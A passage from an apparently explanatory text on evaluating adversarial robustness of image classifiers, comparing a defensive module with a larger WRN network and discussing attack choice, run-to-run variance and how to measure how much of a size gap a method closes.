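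| Training data | About 340 million images seen against 100 million | The same |
| Training compute | The same | Slightly more with the module |
| Inference compute | About 70% less for the smaller network | Almost the same |
| Attack | AutoAttack | The worst result from FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and the Carlini–Wagner attack |

The module's gain falls from 5.0 points to 3.0 when the results being compared all use the same attack, AutoAttack. The attack settings also have to match, because a shortened version of AutoAttack made the scores in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* about half a point too high.

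The number of training runs determines how much of the remaining difference could be chance. Wu, Xia and Wang found standard deviations of up to 0.4 points between runs of similar small networks. If runs vary that much here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The module's gain of 3.0 points is about five times that, and the WRN-82-8's gain of 0.9 points is about one and a half times. Large networks trained on hundreds of millions of images may vary less, but repeating their training to check takes a lot of compute.

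Neither claim yet shows that a method closes the gap between sizes. That takes four results, for a small and a large network, each with and without the method. If the large network leads by $g_0$ points without the method and $g_1$ with it, the share of the gap closed is

$$1-\frac{g_1}{g_0}.$$

For the module, the large network is a WRN-34-10. Its lead grew from 3.9 points to 4.3, so the share is −10%. For the WRN-82-8 and WRN-70-16, the four results would come from training each network on 100 million images and again on 340 million, with all other settings identical, but only two of those runs exist.

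The change in the gap is also noisier than any single score because it combines four of them. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.4 points between runs, the change has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the 0.4-point widening with the module could easily be chance. Training each of the four networks five times would reduce the standard deviation of the change to about 0.36 points, enough to detect a one-point change, but would take twenty training runs.
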